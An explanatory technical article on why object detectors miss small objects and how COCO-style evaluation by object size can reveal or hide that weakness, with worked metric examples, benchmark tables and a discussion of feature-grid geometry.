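# Why object detectors miss small objects, and how evaluation by size can reveal or hide it

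## How detectors are scored and what counts as small

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class label, such as "car", and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Detectors are used in driver assistance, aerial search, medical imaging and factory inspection, where the object of interest may cover very few pixels. They are much worse at detecting small objects than large ones. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of DyHead, then among the best detectors. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, DyHead scored 28.3% for small objects, 50.3% for medium ones and 57.5% for large ones. These scores depend on a series of counting rules and on a definition of "small" that many researchers do not share.

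### From boxes to counts

In a made-up example, a street photograph shows five cars. Human annotators have drawn a box around each car and labeled it, and these labeled boxes are the ground truth. A detector returns six boxes labeled "car". None will match an annotator's box to the pixel, so scoring needs some tolerance.

A detector's box is usually compared with the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Suppose the most distant car fills 20×20 pixels, and the detector's box has the right size but sits 4 pixels too far right and 4 too low. The overlap is 16×16 = 256 pixels. Together the boxes cover 400 + 400 − 256 = 544 pixels, so the IoU is 256/544, or 0.47. This is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the box does not count as a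 correct detection.

The scoring code that Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote for COCO processes predicted boxes in order of confidence, from highest to lowest. It matches each one to the unmatched ground-truth box of the same class with which it has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU reaches the threshold. A predicted box with a match is a true positive (TP), one without a match is a false positive (FP), and a ground-truth box left unmatched is a false negative (FN). Padilla, Netto and da Silva point out in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (2020) that true negatives are not counted, because any image contains an infinite number of boxes that a detector should not draw.

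Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN). The five cars are labelled A to E, and E is the distant one. Here are the six boxes in order of confidence, with precision and recall recalculated after each one.

| Rank | Confidence | Best IoU | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
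|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 (car A) | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 (car B) | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 (car A again) | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.68 (car C) | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 (car E) | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.57 (car D) | true positive | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

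Car E counts as two errors, a false positive for the box and a false negative for the car, although a person looking at the picture would probably say the detector had found it.

### The confidence threshold and F1

In practice, someone sets a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box below it. The F1 score combines precision and recall at that threshold. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low. F1 changes with the threshold even when the detector and photograph stay the same. A threshold of 0.85 leaves two boxes, with a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. A threshold of 0.60 leaves four boxes and gives an F1 of 0.67, while 0.25 leaves all six and gives an F1 of 0.73.

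An F1 score means little without its threshold, and researchers choose thresholds differently. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a detector for British mammals, uses 0.62, where F1 peaks on the validation images, and suggests 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false positives. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested detectors for aerial search and rescue. They also chose the threshold where F1 peaks, using clear-weather images, but kept it fixed when they added artificial smoke, rain and darkness, because a rescue team commits to one threshold before a mission. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) uses 0.05, which discards very few detections. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for rip currents, uses the threshold where F2, a score similar to F1 that gives recall more weight, peaks on validation images.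 It reports F1 at that same threshold, so its F1 figures may not be the best its detectors could reach.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of threshold by using the whole ranked list. Lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and the six rows of the table become six points on a precision-recall curve. The raw curve zigzags, because precision drops at every false positive and recovers at later true positives. Scoring programs flatten the zigzag: they give each recall level the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. For the street photograph this yields:

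- 1.00 for recall up to 0.40
- 0.75 for recall above 0.40 and up to 0.60
- 0.67 for recall above 0.60 and up to 0.80
- 0 for recall above 0.80, which the detector never reaches

The last line shows how missed objects affect the score, as *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) explains in its account of the COCO measure. AP is the area under these steps: 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.667 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.683.

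COCO's code approximates the area under the precision-recall curve by averaging the precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1. Of these levels, 41 have precision 1.00, 20 have 0.75, 20 have 0.667 and 20 have 0, for an average of 0.686. An older convention with 11 levels would give 0.712. In a longer example with 24 detections of 15 objects, Padilla and colleagues obtained 26.84% with 11 levels and 24.56% with the exact area.

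Their matching also differs from COCO's. When two boxes overlap the same object, they count the box with the higher IoU as correct, even if its confidence is lower. In their example, a box with 54% confidence is therefore the true positive and one with 71% is a false positive. COCO matches the more confident box first, so it would reverse that result if the 71% box cleared the IoU threshold. Details like these can cause differences of a point or two between papers.

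An IoU of 0.5 is lenient, so COCO's code repeats the whole calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the street photograph, box 6 turns into a false positive at 0.60, box 4 at 0.70, box 2 at 0.85 and box 1 at 0.90. AP falls accordingly:

| IoU threshold | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP for cars | 0.686 | 0.554 | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0 |

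The mean over all ten IoU thresholds is 0.39, a little over half the score at 0.5 alone. The whole drop comes from boxes that are on the right car but fit it loosely.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of such figures over classes. If the same detector scored 0.21 for pedestrians, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.30, however many cars and pedestrians the images contained. (For F1, some researchers pool the counts of all classes and others average over classes.) COCO's results tables use "AP" for this mean and "AP_S" for the version that covers only small objects.

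### Four meanings of "small"

COCO defines object size by absolute area. Small objects cover less than 32×32 pixels (1,024), medium objects cover between 32×32 and 96×96 pixels (9,216), and large objects cover more than that. *Advancements in Small-Object Detection (2023–2025)* (2025), a systematic review of 112 studies, adopts these size bins as the common standard.

For aerial and infrared images the small bin is far too wide. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of distant birds and drones, contains 35,952 labelled targets. COCO's rule makes 99.0% of them small and none of them large, so a split by COCO's bins says almost nothing about which targets are hard. Specialists therefore cut the bin into finer classes, each in their own way:

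- *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) places cuts at 8×8 and 16×16 pixels. The lower one matches the finest grid on which detectors of the YOLO family work, with one cell for every 8 pixels.
- AI-TOD is an aerial dataset of 700,621 objects that average 12.8 pixels. As *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) describes it, objects of 2 to 8 pixels are "very tiny", those of 8 to 16 "tiny", those of 16 to 32 "small" and those of 32 to 64 "medium".
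- Cheng and colleagues built two datasets, of driving scenes and aerial views, with cuts at 144, 400 and 1,024 pixels of area (squares of 12, 20 and 32 pixels). They left objects above 2,000 pixels out of the scoring altogether.

"Small" and "tiny" mean different sizes in different fields. *Small Object Detection*, a survey by Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues (2025), reports a usage of "tiny" that covers anything up to 4,500 pixels. A square of that area is about 67 pixels on a side, well inside COCO's medium bin. In infrared work, a small target is typically under 9×9 pixels, according to the definition that *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) takes from the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers.

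Other researchers measure an object by its share of the image. Their cut-offs vary roughly tenfold. The systematic review mentions 0.1%, the infrared overview 0.12%, and the survey by Nikouei and colleagues 1%, while *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection* (2026) gives a range of 0.08% to 0.58%. It is also easy to confuse a share of the image's area with a share of its side length. Nikouei and colleagues equate 30×30 pixels in a 2048×2048 image with 1.5% of the image, but 1.5% is the share of the side length (30 divided by 2048). The share of the area is 0.02%.

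Objects in two datasets can be similar in absolute size but very different in relative size. *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (2019) defines absolute size as the square root of the box's area, and relative size as the square root of the box's share of the image. People in the street dataset CityPersons have an average absolute size of 79.8 pixels, compared with 99.5 for objects in COCO. Their average relative sizes are 0.055 and 0.190, a more than threefold difference.

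COCO's size classes and the relative definitions can disagree about the same object. TT100K is a Chinese dataset of 2048×2048-pixel street views. A 50×50-pixel traffic sign in one of these images has an area of 2,500 pixels, which is medium under COCO's definition, but it fills 0.06% of the image, so it is small under the 0.1% rule. Conversely, a 30×30-pixel drone in a 320×256 infrared frame is small under COCO's definition but fills 1.1% of the frame, which is too much to count as small under any relative definition above.

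The better measure depends on how the image is processed before detection. If a system shrinks the whole street view to 640×640, the sign becomes about 16 pixels wide, and its share of the image is the better guide. If the system instead cuts the image into tiles at full resolution, the sign stays 50 pixels wide and COCO's measure fits. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used full-resolution tiles with HERIDAL, a set of 4000×3000 photographs of people in wilderness. Most of those people are medium by COCO's rule, although even a 96×96 box, the top of the medium bin, covers only 0.08% of the frame.

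The fourth meaning of "small" is rank by size within a class. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), sorted the objects of each class by box area and called the bottom 10% extra-small, the next 20% small, the middle 40% medium, the next 20% large and the top 10% extra-large. A "small" aeroplane can therefore have more pixels than a "large" bottle. This definition doesn't help to find out how many pixels a detector needs, but it separates the effect of size from the effect of class. Fixed pixel bins mix the two, because some kinds of object are nearly always small.

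### Two questions

In the street photograph, the detector missed the smallest car. If it had missed the largest one instead, with the same confidences and IoUs in the table, its precision, recall, F1 and AP would have been the same. Whether a detector fails on small objects is therefore a separate question from whether its score shows that failure.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much object size affects detection because they evaluated by size in different ways. The organisers of PASCAL VOC 2007, an earlier benchmark of consumer photographs, computed average precision (AP) while ignoring all objects below a size limit, and raised the limit step by step. Each score therefore included all the objects above the limit, and the organisers saw only a "limited preference for large objects". Hoiem and colleagues scored each size group separately on the same benchmark and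 found that size was the best single predictor of performance.

Scoring large and small objects separately can also mislead by exaggerating the gap between them. Hoiem and colleagues explain that precision depends on how many objects there are to find. Suppose a detector finds half of 1,000 large objects and half of 100 small ones, with 100 false positives in each group. It found the same share of both, but its precision is 83% (500/600) for the large objects and 33% (50/150) for the small ones.

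## Benchmark scores split by size: what they show and what they leave out

COCO's scoring code prints separate scores for small, medium and large objects, so most papers on new detectors report the size gap, even when they aren't about small objects. D-FINE-L, a real-time detector that takes about 6 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, is a typical case. *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* (Huang, Kane and colleagues, 2026) lists its AP as 36.5 for small objects, 58.0 for medium and 71.9 for large.

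### The gap in current detectors

*GTR* (2026) compares the detector it introduces, also called GTR, with dozens of others on COCO's 5,000 validation images. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the same images and reports the highest small-object score in any of these comparisons, 47.5, for the largest and slowest version of its model. For an older reference point, *Augmentation for small object detection* (Kisantal, Wojna and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the leaderboard of the 2017 COCO challenge, including the scores of the winner, a system from the company Megvii.

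| Detector | Overall AP | Small | Medium | Large | Large minus small | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii, 2017 challenge | 52.6 | 34.3 | 55.6 | 66.0 | 31.7 | Kisantal and colleagues |
| D-FINE-L | 54.0 | 36.5 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | Huang and colleagues |
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 31.4 | *GTR* |
| GTR-L | 58.9 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 33.6 | *GTR* |
| D-FINE-X | 59.3 | 42.3 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 34.1 | *GTR* |
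| RF-DETR 2XL | 60.1 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 | 33.0 | Robinson and colleagues |
| RF-DETR Max | 61.8 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 76.0 | 28.5 | Robinson and colleagues |

The 2017 row gives historical context but isn't directly comparable with the others. The organisers scored challenge entries on a separate set of test images, and competition teams can use as much computing time per image as they like, while the other rows come from model families designed for speed. Still, scores have risen at every size, and the gap between small and large objects remains. It was 32 points in 2017 and is between 29 and 35 in these newer detectors.

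*DINOv3* (2025) reports a higher overall score than those in the table, about 66 on COCO with a network of 7 billion parameters, and describes performance on benchmarks like COCO as "mostly saturated". That may be fair for large objects, where the last four detectors in the table are within half a point of each other, but it is hard to say of small objects, where the best of the four still scores below 50.

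AP for small objects falls when the detector misses objects, when it ranks false positives above correct boxes, and when its boxes are on the right objects but too loose for the stricter IoU thresholds. An AP of 47.5 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 47.5% of small objects.

Scores split by size are useful even for choosing between two detectors. In the comparison in *GTR*, the "S" versions of RF-DETR and D-FINE have overall APs of 52.9 and 50.7. RF-DETR's lead comes from large objects (73.0 against 66.5) and medium ones (58.3 against 54.6). It is slightly behind on small objects (32.0 against 32.7), so the overall figure would mislead anyone who needs to detect distant pedestrians.

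Splitting scores by size can also show where an improvement comes from. Extra training on Objects365, a larger collection of labelled photographs, raised the GTR-L detector's overall AP from 55.5 to 58.9. AP rose by 5.6 points for small objects, 2.9 for medium ones and 1.2 for large ones. For the smaller GTR-S, it rose by 5.3 points for small objects and did not rise for large ones.

Published figures for the same detector differ, and the small-object figures often differ most. D-FINE-L has a small-object AP of 36.5 in the table above, but *GTR* lists it at 40.0 because that version, too, had extra training on Objects365. YOLO11-M has a small-object AP of 33.4 according to Huang and colleagues, 33.0 in *GTR* and 29.1 according to Robinson and colleagues. Its large-object AP varies much less, from 67.9 to 66.3. Robinson and colleagues scored the same reduced-precision version of the model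 that they timed, and they could not reproduce the published accuracy. They suspect that the developers' evaluation removes duplicate boxes differently from the software that people run in practice. A lead of one or two points in small-object AP between figures from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better at detecting small objects.

### How the code fills a bin

The code by Dollár and Lin doesn't sort one list of results into three piles. It repeats the matching for each size bin. For one image, one class, one bin and one IoU threshold, it works as follows:

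1. It marks every ground-truth object whose area lies outside the bin as "ignored". Crowd regions, where annotators drew one outline around a whole group, get this mark in every bin.
2. It ranks the detector's boxes for that class by confidence and keeps the top 100.
3. It takes the boxes in that order and looks for a match among the objects in the bin. If none of them reaches the IoU threshold, it tries the ignored objects.
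4. A box that matches an object in the bin is a true positive, whatever the size of the box. A box that matches an ignored object disappears from the count.
5. A box with no match at all is a false positive if its own area lies in the bin. If its area lies outside, it disappears from the count as well.
6. Objects in the bin that have no match are false negatives.

The code then pools the results from all images, computes AP for each class, and averages over classes. The size ranges include their endpoints, so an object of exactly 1,024 pixels counts as both small and medium.

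Steps 1 and 4 are sensible. If the code simply deleted the objects outside the bin, a good 31×31 box on a 33×33 object would have nothing to match and would count as a false positive in the small bin. Step 5 is a compromise. A stray box on empty road has no true object from which to take a size, so the code uses the only size available, that of the box. (If annotators overlooked a small object, a correct box on it is "stray" too.)

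Crowd regions, where an annotator has outlined a dense group of objects as one region, often contain small objects. The evaluation code lets any number of boxes match a crowd region, ignores them all, and counts no misses there. If a flock of distant birds is outlined this way, a detector that finds every bird gets the same score as one that finds none.

#### The limit of 100

According to the comments at the top of the code, the limit is on detections per image. In the standard setting, however, the code applies it to each class in each image, so with COCO's 80 classes a detector could submit 8,000 boxes for a single photograph.

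Outputting a long list of boxes can raise a detector's AP, because errors at low confidence lower AP very little. *Probabilistic Object Detection* gives an extreme example with SSD-300, an older detector. Lowering its confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 increased its false positives, counted by the paper's own matching rule, from 4,746 to 324,067, or about 65 per image. Its mAP still rose from 15.0 to 19.3, because the longer list also contained more correct boxes.

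The limit of 100 boxes rarely matters in everyday photographs, but in an aerial photograph with 150 cars, it caps recall for cars at 0.67. It can also hurt small objects more than large ones, because the code keeps only the 100 most confident boxes before it filters by size. If 80 of those boxes are on nearby cars, only 20 are left for all the distant ones.

#### Classes that drop out

If a class has no objects in a size bin, the code leaves it out of that bin's mean. There is little alternative, since recall would be zero divided by zero, but leaving the class out has two odd effects.

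If the test images contain no small objects of a class, small false detections of that class don't affect small-object AP. For example, when there are no small buses, a detector can draw 500 small "bus" boxes on hedges and shop windows without lowering its small-object AP. Those boxes do count in the overall score if the images contain some larger buses.

The size bins also average over different classes. Suppose a detector has an AP of 0.30 for birds and 0.60 for buses, regardless of object size. If the test images include large examples of both classes but small examples only of birds, small-object AP is 0.30 and large-object AP is 0.45. This 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in classes. The effect is smaller on COCO, with its 80 classes and 5,000 images, than on a specialist dataset with three or four classes.

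Empty bins may also explain some puzzling figures from Robinson and colleagues. Besides COCO, they tested detectors on RF100-VL, a collection of 100 datasets from many fields, and averaged the scores over all 100. YOLOv11-M has an overall AP of 57.0 there, which is higher than its AP for small (7.3), medium (46.1) or large objects (48.6). The other YOLO models show the same pattern. RF-DETR's medium version has more normal scores on the same datasets, with an overall AP of 61.7 that falls between its scores for small (35.8), medium (56.5) and large objects (70.0).

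When a dataset has no objects in a size bin, COCO's code returns −1 as the bin's score. If those values are left in when averaging over 100 datasets, the average is too low for any bin that is empty in some datasets, while the overall score is unaffected. This mistake would produce results like these, but it is only a guess that it happened here. Either way, these rows don't establish that YOLO models are five times worse than RF-DETR at small objects.

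### Errors that land in another bin

Step 5 means that a failure on a small object can show up in the medium bin. In a made-up test set of 100 small objects, scored at one confidence threshold and an IoU threshold of 0.5, a detector finds 60 of the objects and draws 5 small stray boxes on the background. For 25 of the 40 missed objects, it draws a box in the right place but makes it much too big, at 33×33 pixels around a 20×20 object. The IoU is 400/1,089, or 0.37, so there is no match.

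A person would count all 30 wrong boxes as small-object errors. But 25 of them measure 33×33 pixels, and their area of 1,089 pixels is just over the limit of 1,024, so they count in the medium bin. Suppose the detector had 90 true positives and 5 false positives in the medium bin.

| | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bin, as the code counts it | 60 | 5 | 0.92 |
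| Small bin, if the 25 oversized boxes counted there | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Medium bin, without the 25 oversized boxes | 90 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Medium bin, as the code counts it | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |

The detector now appears to be more precise on small objects than on medium ones. An engineer who trusted the split would look for a nonexistent problem with medium objects.

All 40 misses count against the small bin, where recall is 0.60 under either way of counting, so small-object AP cannot get far above 0.60 at this IoU threshold. But the 25 oversized boxes do not count as false positives in that bin. The effect on AP depends on their confidence scores. If they all rank below the last correct box, small-object AP is the same with or without them. If they are scattered through the list, as is more likely, small-object AP comes out too high and medium-object AP too low.

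Even an accurate box can fall in a different size bin from its object. A 33×33 pixel box around a 30×30 object has an IoU of 0.83. At the seven IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, it is a true positive in the small bin. At 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 it has no match, and its size makes it a false positive in the medium bin. COCO's main score averages over all ten thresholds, so this happens often near the border between bins.

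Errors on large objects can also count against a detector in the small bin. If it puts a 25×25 box labelled "bus" on the wheel of a bus that fills 200×200 pixels, the box is a false positive in the small bin.

### Mask area and box area

For COCO's own objects, the area in the annotation file is the number of pixels inside the outline that annotators traced, called the mask, rather than the width times height used so far. A ball that fits exactly into a 36×36 box covers about 1,018 pixels, because a circle fills only 79% of the square around it. The ball therefore counts as small in COCO, although the area of its box, 1,296 pixels, would make it medium.

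The difference between box area and pixel area is larger for long, thin objects. A ski lying diagonally across a 60×60 box might cover 600 of the box's 3,600 pixels. *Probabilistic Object Detection* gives an extreme example of a mismatch between box and shape, in which a predicted box on an aeroplane passes the IoU threshold of 0.5 while covering only 16% of the aeroplane's pixels.

Wood and Chollet (2022), in *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation*, ran into this difference when they rewrote COCO's scores for KerasCV, a software library, so that researchers could follow the scores during training. To check their version, they drew random images from COCO, randomly shifted and stretched the true boxes slightly, and treated the altered boxes as a detector's output. The paper's text gives the maximum change as 10%, but its formulas give 20%. Wood and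 Chollet then scored these boxes with both KerasCV and pycocotools, the standard package that contains COCO's code, and repeated each test ten times.

| Score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mAP | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| Small objects | 0.054 | 0.202 |
| Medium objects | 0.055 | 0.156 |
| Large objects | 0.028 | 0.150 |

The two programs give nearly the same overall score. On the same images and boxes, their small-object scores differ by more than 5 points on average and by 20 points in the worst case. For comparison, RF-DETR's small-object AP rises by 4.3 points between its two largest versions.

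Wood and Chollet attribute the difference to how the two libraries measure object size. Pycocotools assigns a ground-truth object to a size bin by its mask area, while KerasCV uses its box area. They justify using box area by pointing out that most people who train a detector have boxes but no masks.

They also write that pycocotools does no filtering on predicted boxes, which is only partly right. The code keeps a box of any size if it has matched an object in the bin, but it removes unmatched boxes whose area lies outside the bin. This removal step has its own comment in the source, and the example with the 25 oversized boxes depends entirely on it.

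The distinction matters for the experiment because KerasCV filters both true and predicted boxes by area before matching them. Suppose a square object measures 31×31 pixels and its altered box measures 33×33, which gives an IoU of 0.88. Pycocotools counts a true positive in the small bin at most thresholds. KerasCV counts a miss in the small bin, where the predicted box has been removed, and a false positive in the medium bin, where the true object is absent. Wood and Chollet changed the size of every box at random, so this must have happened to many objects near the borders between size bins. Some of the 20 points probably come from the order of the steps and not from the masks, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

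The test shows that two careful implementations of "small-object AP" can give very different numbers. It does not show how much the two programs' scores would differ for a real detector, because the altered boxes included no missed objects and no stray boxes on the background, which are the errors that real detectors make most often on small objects.

COCO's own code has the same problem. Pycocotools sorts labeled objects into size bins by mask area, but it normally measures a predicted box by the area of its rectangle. The ball above is a small object, but if a detector predicts a box of exactly the right size in the wrong place, pycocotools counts it as a medium false positive.

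Nearly everyone who works outside COCO has to make a choice of this kind. *YOLO-Z* (2021), a paper on a detector for autonomous racing and driving, reports that the size-specific scores in its software worked only with the COCO dataset, so it uses a custom version with the same limits of 32×32 and 96×96. Its bins therefore have the same names as COCO's but not necessarily the same contents, and readers can't tell whether the contents match if a paper says only "we report AP_S".

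### Pixels in the file and pixels in the network

COCO's code measures objects in the original image, but most detectors resize the image first. A 40×40-pixel sign in a frame 3,840 pixels wide counts as a medium object, even though it shrinks to about 7×7 pixels when the frame is resized to 640 pixels wide. A 30×30-pixel cup in a photograph already 640 pixels wide keeps its size and covers about twenty times as many pixels as the resized sign, but COCO counts it as small.

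If the detector misses such signs, the medium score falls. The cause is still a lack of pixels.

COCO's photographs are mostly about 640 pixels wide, so the distortion there is milder, but the input size still has a clear effect. When Robinson and colleagues changed only the input size, reducing it from 640×640 to 576×576, small-object AP fell by 1.1 points (from 35.9 to 34.8), medium-object AP by 0.6 and large-object AP by 0.1.

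The versions of RF-DETR show the same thing over a wider range. RF-DETR cuts the resized image into square patches and turns each patch into one token, so patch size matters as well as image size.

| Version | Input width | Patch width | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 384 | 16 | 25.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| S | 512 | 16 | 32.0 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| M | 576 | 16 | 36.1 | 59.7 | 73.8 |
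| L | 704 | 16 | 39.0 | 61.0 | 73.9 |
| 2XL | 880 | 20 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 |
| Max | 828 | 12 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 76.0 |

From N to L, small-object AP rises by almost 14 points and large-object AP by 4. Not all of this is due to resolution, because L also has two more layers in the part of the network that produces the boxes. The last two rows, 2XL and Max, are a more informative comparison. Max has a slightly smaller input than 2XL but much finer patches, with 69 across the image instead of 44. Its small-object AP is 4.3 points higher and its large-object AP is 0.2 points lower, though other settings also changed a little. Max is also much slower, taking 98 milliseconds per image on the graphics card that Robinson and colleagues used, compared with 17 for 2XL.

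A small-object score describes a detector at a particular input size. Scores from different papers are hard to compare if the papers don't report that size, and running the detector at a lower resolution is likely to reduce accuracy on small objects first.

### Different objects in one bin

The small bin covers objects with areas up to 1,024 pixels. It includes both an 8×8-pixel object and a 31×31-pixel one, which has fifteen times the area. The finest grid in YOLO detectors and GTR has 8-pixel cells, so at full image resolution the smaller object fills one cell and the larger one fills about fifteen.

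A single score for all small objects can hide the fact that a detector misses nearly all of the tiniest ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 small objects, of which 800 are between 24 and 32 pixels wide and 200 are under 12. One detector finds 70% of the larger group and 5% of the tiny one, or 560 + 10 = 570 objects. Another finds 60% and 45%, or 480 + 90 = 570. Both have a recall of 0.57 in the small bin, but the second would be far more useful for search and rescue from the air, where a person can be under 12 pixels wide.

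Because the small bin covers a wide range of sizes, its scores also depend on the dataset. If the second half of a test set comes from a higher altitude and most objects shrink from 28 pixels to 10, they all stay in the small bin, but small-object AP drops even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Different numbers of objects

To correct for the effect of object counts on precision, Hoiem and colleagues proposed a measure called normalised AP. Ordinary precision is

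precision = R × n / (R × n + F)

where R is recall, n is the number of objects in the group and F is the number of false positives. Hoiem and colleagues replace n with a constant N that is the same for every group, and then compute AP from the new precision values as usual. In the earlier example, with half of each group found and 100 false positives in each, N = 500 turns the precisions of 83% and 33% into 250/(250 + 100), or 71%, for both. The difference has gone, as it should.

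The choice of N is arbitrary, but it does little harm. A larger N raises all the precision values, but at any given threshold it doesn't change which group has the higher precision, because that depends only on the ratio of R to F.

The correction assumes that the number of false positives would stay the same if there were more objects. That is reasonable for stray boxes on the background, but not for boxes that fit loosely around real objects. In the example with the 25 oversized boxes, five times as many small objects would have led to about five times as many oversized boxes. Where loose boxes are the main error, normalised AP overstates how well the detector performs on a rare group.

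It also doesn't account for the greater number of places where a detector can put a small box by mistake. A 640×640 pixel image has room for 400 non-overlapping squares of 32×32 pixels but only 36 of 96×96. If a detector is equally likely to mistake any patch of background for an object, it will produce more small false positives than large ones, and F in the formula will reflect that. Whether this is a distortion or a real part of what makes small objects hard to detect is a matter of opinion.

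COCO's code does not normalise for the number of objects in each size group, but unequal numbers do not seem to explain the gap between small and large objects across the whole dataset. Kisantal and colleagues found that 41% of the objects in COCO's training images are small, 34% medium and 24% large. If the validation images are similar, small objects score far lower even though their greater number should raise their score. The balance can be quite different within single classes, because the dataset has many distant birds and few distant beds.

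Objects in specialist datasets can be so unevenly distributed across size bins that comparing scores between bins means little. In AVID, the dataset of distant birds and drones, the medium score would be computed from roughly 360 of almost 36,000 targets.

### Classes with few objects

COCO's mean AP gives each class the same weight, whether it has thousands of objects or a handful. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out that the interpolation in AP is a particular problem for classes with very few objects. Their example is the toaster class, which has nine objects in COCO's validation images.

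With nine toasters, recall can only change in steps of one ninth. The code still samples precision at 101 recall levels, but those samples can take at most nine different values, and each toaster accounts for about eleven of them. When the code splits the toasters by size, a bin may contain only two or three.

When a bin has only two small toasters, one mistake can change AP a lot. If the detector finds both and makes no errors, AP is 1. If it also labels a radio as a toaster, with higher confidence than either real toaster, precision after each box is 0, then 1/2, then 2/3. After interpolation, precision is 2/3 at all 101 recall levels, so AP is 0.67. With 100 small toasters, all found, the same mistake would lower AP only from 1 to 0.99.

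A single radio lowered small-object AP for its class by 33 points, which lowers the average over all 80 classes by 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues list the medium version of their detector at 35.4 for small objects and its closest rival, DEIM-D-FINE-M, at 35.3, a gap of only 0.1 points.

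## Geometry: why few pixels lead to missed and misplaced boxes

Every detector in the tables above does worse on small objects than on large ones. The counting rules can distort this gap, but there are geometric reasons to expect one. A detector converts the image into coarse grids, learns each object through a few grid cells, and gets credit only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. Each of these steps is harder for an object 12 pixels wide than for one 96 pixels wide.

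### A 12-pixel object on three grids

Most detectors pass the image through a network that produces feature maps. A feature map is a grid whose cells each hold a list of numbers, often hundreds, computed from one region of the image. The distance between neighbouring cells, in input pixels, is the stride. The detector YOLOv10n predicts objects on three grids, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). For a 640×640 image, these grids have 80×80 cells at stride 8, 40×40 at stride 16 and 20×20 at stride 32.

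An object's width in cells is its width in pixels divided by the stride. For square objects, that gives:

| Stride | 12-pixel object, cells across | 12-pixel object, area in cells | 96-pixel object, area in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 144 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 36 |
| 32 | 0.375 | 0.14 | 9 |

On the finest grid, the 12-pixel object touches between four and nine cells, depending on its position, and fills at most one of them completely. The other cells it touches also contain background. At stride 16, the object covers at most 56% of a cell (144 of 256 pixels), and at stride 32 at most 14%.

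In practice, even more background affects each cell's numbers, because the network computes them from a region larger than the cell. Cheng and colleagues list this contamination by background and neighbouring objects among the main difficulties of small-object detection. But the network learns how much weight to give each pixel rather than simply averaging them, and the surroundings can even help, since a pale speck on open water is more likely to be a boat than a car.

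A coarse grid doesn't have to lose detail either, because each cell can hold many numbers. *TinyDef-DETR* (2025), which describes a detector for faults on power lines, halves the grid's width and height without loss by stacking the four values of each 2×2 block in a single cell. Ordinary downsampling can lose detail, and training mostly on larger objects does little to make a network preserve a few faint pixels.

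### What feature pyramids can restore

The early layers of a network produce fine grids that capture edges and textures but little about what an object is. The late layers produce coarse grids with more information about what the object is and less about its exact position. A feature pyramid enlarges the coarse grids and merges them with the finer ones, so a cell at stride 8 has both kinds of information. But enlarging a grid only repeats or blends its existing values, so the pyramid can't recover detail that is missing from all its levels.

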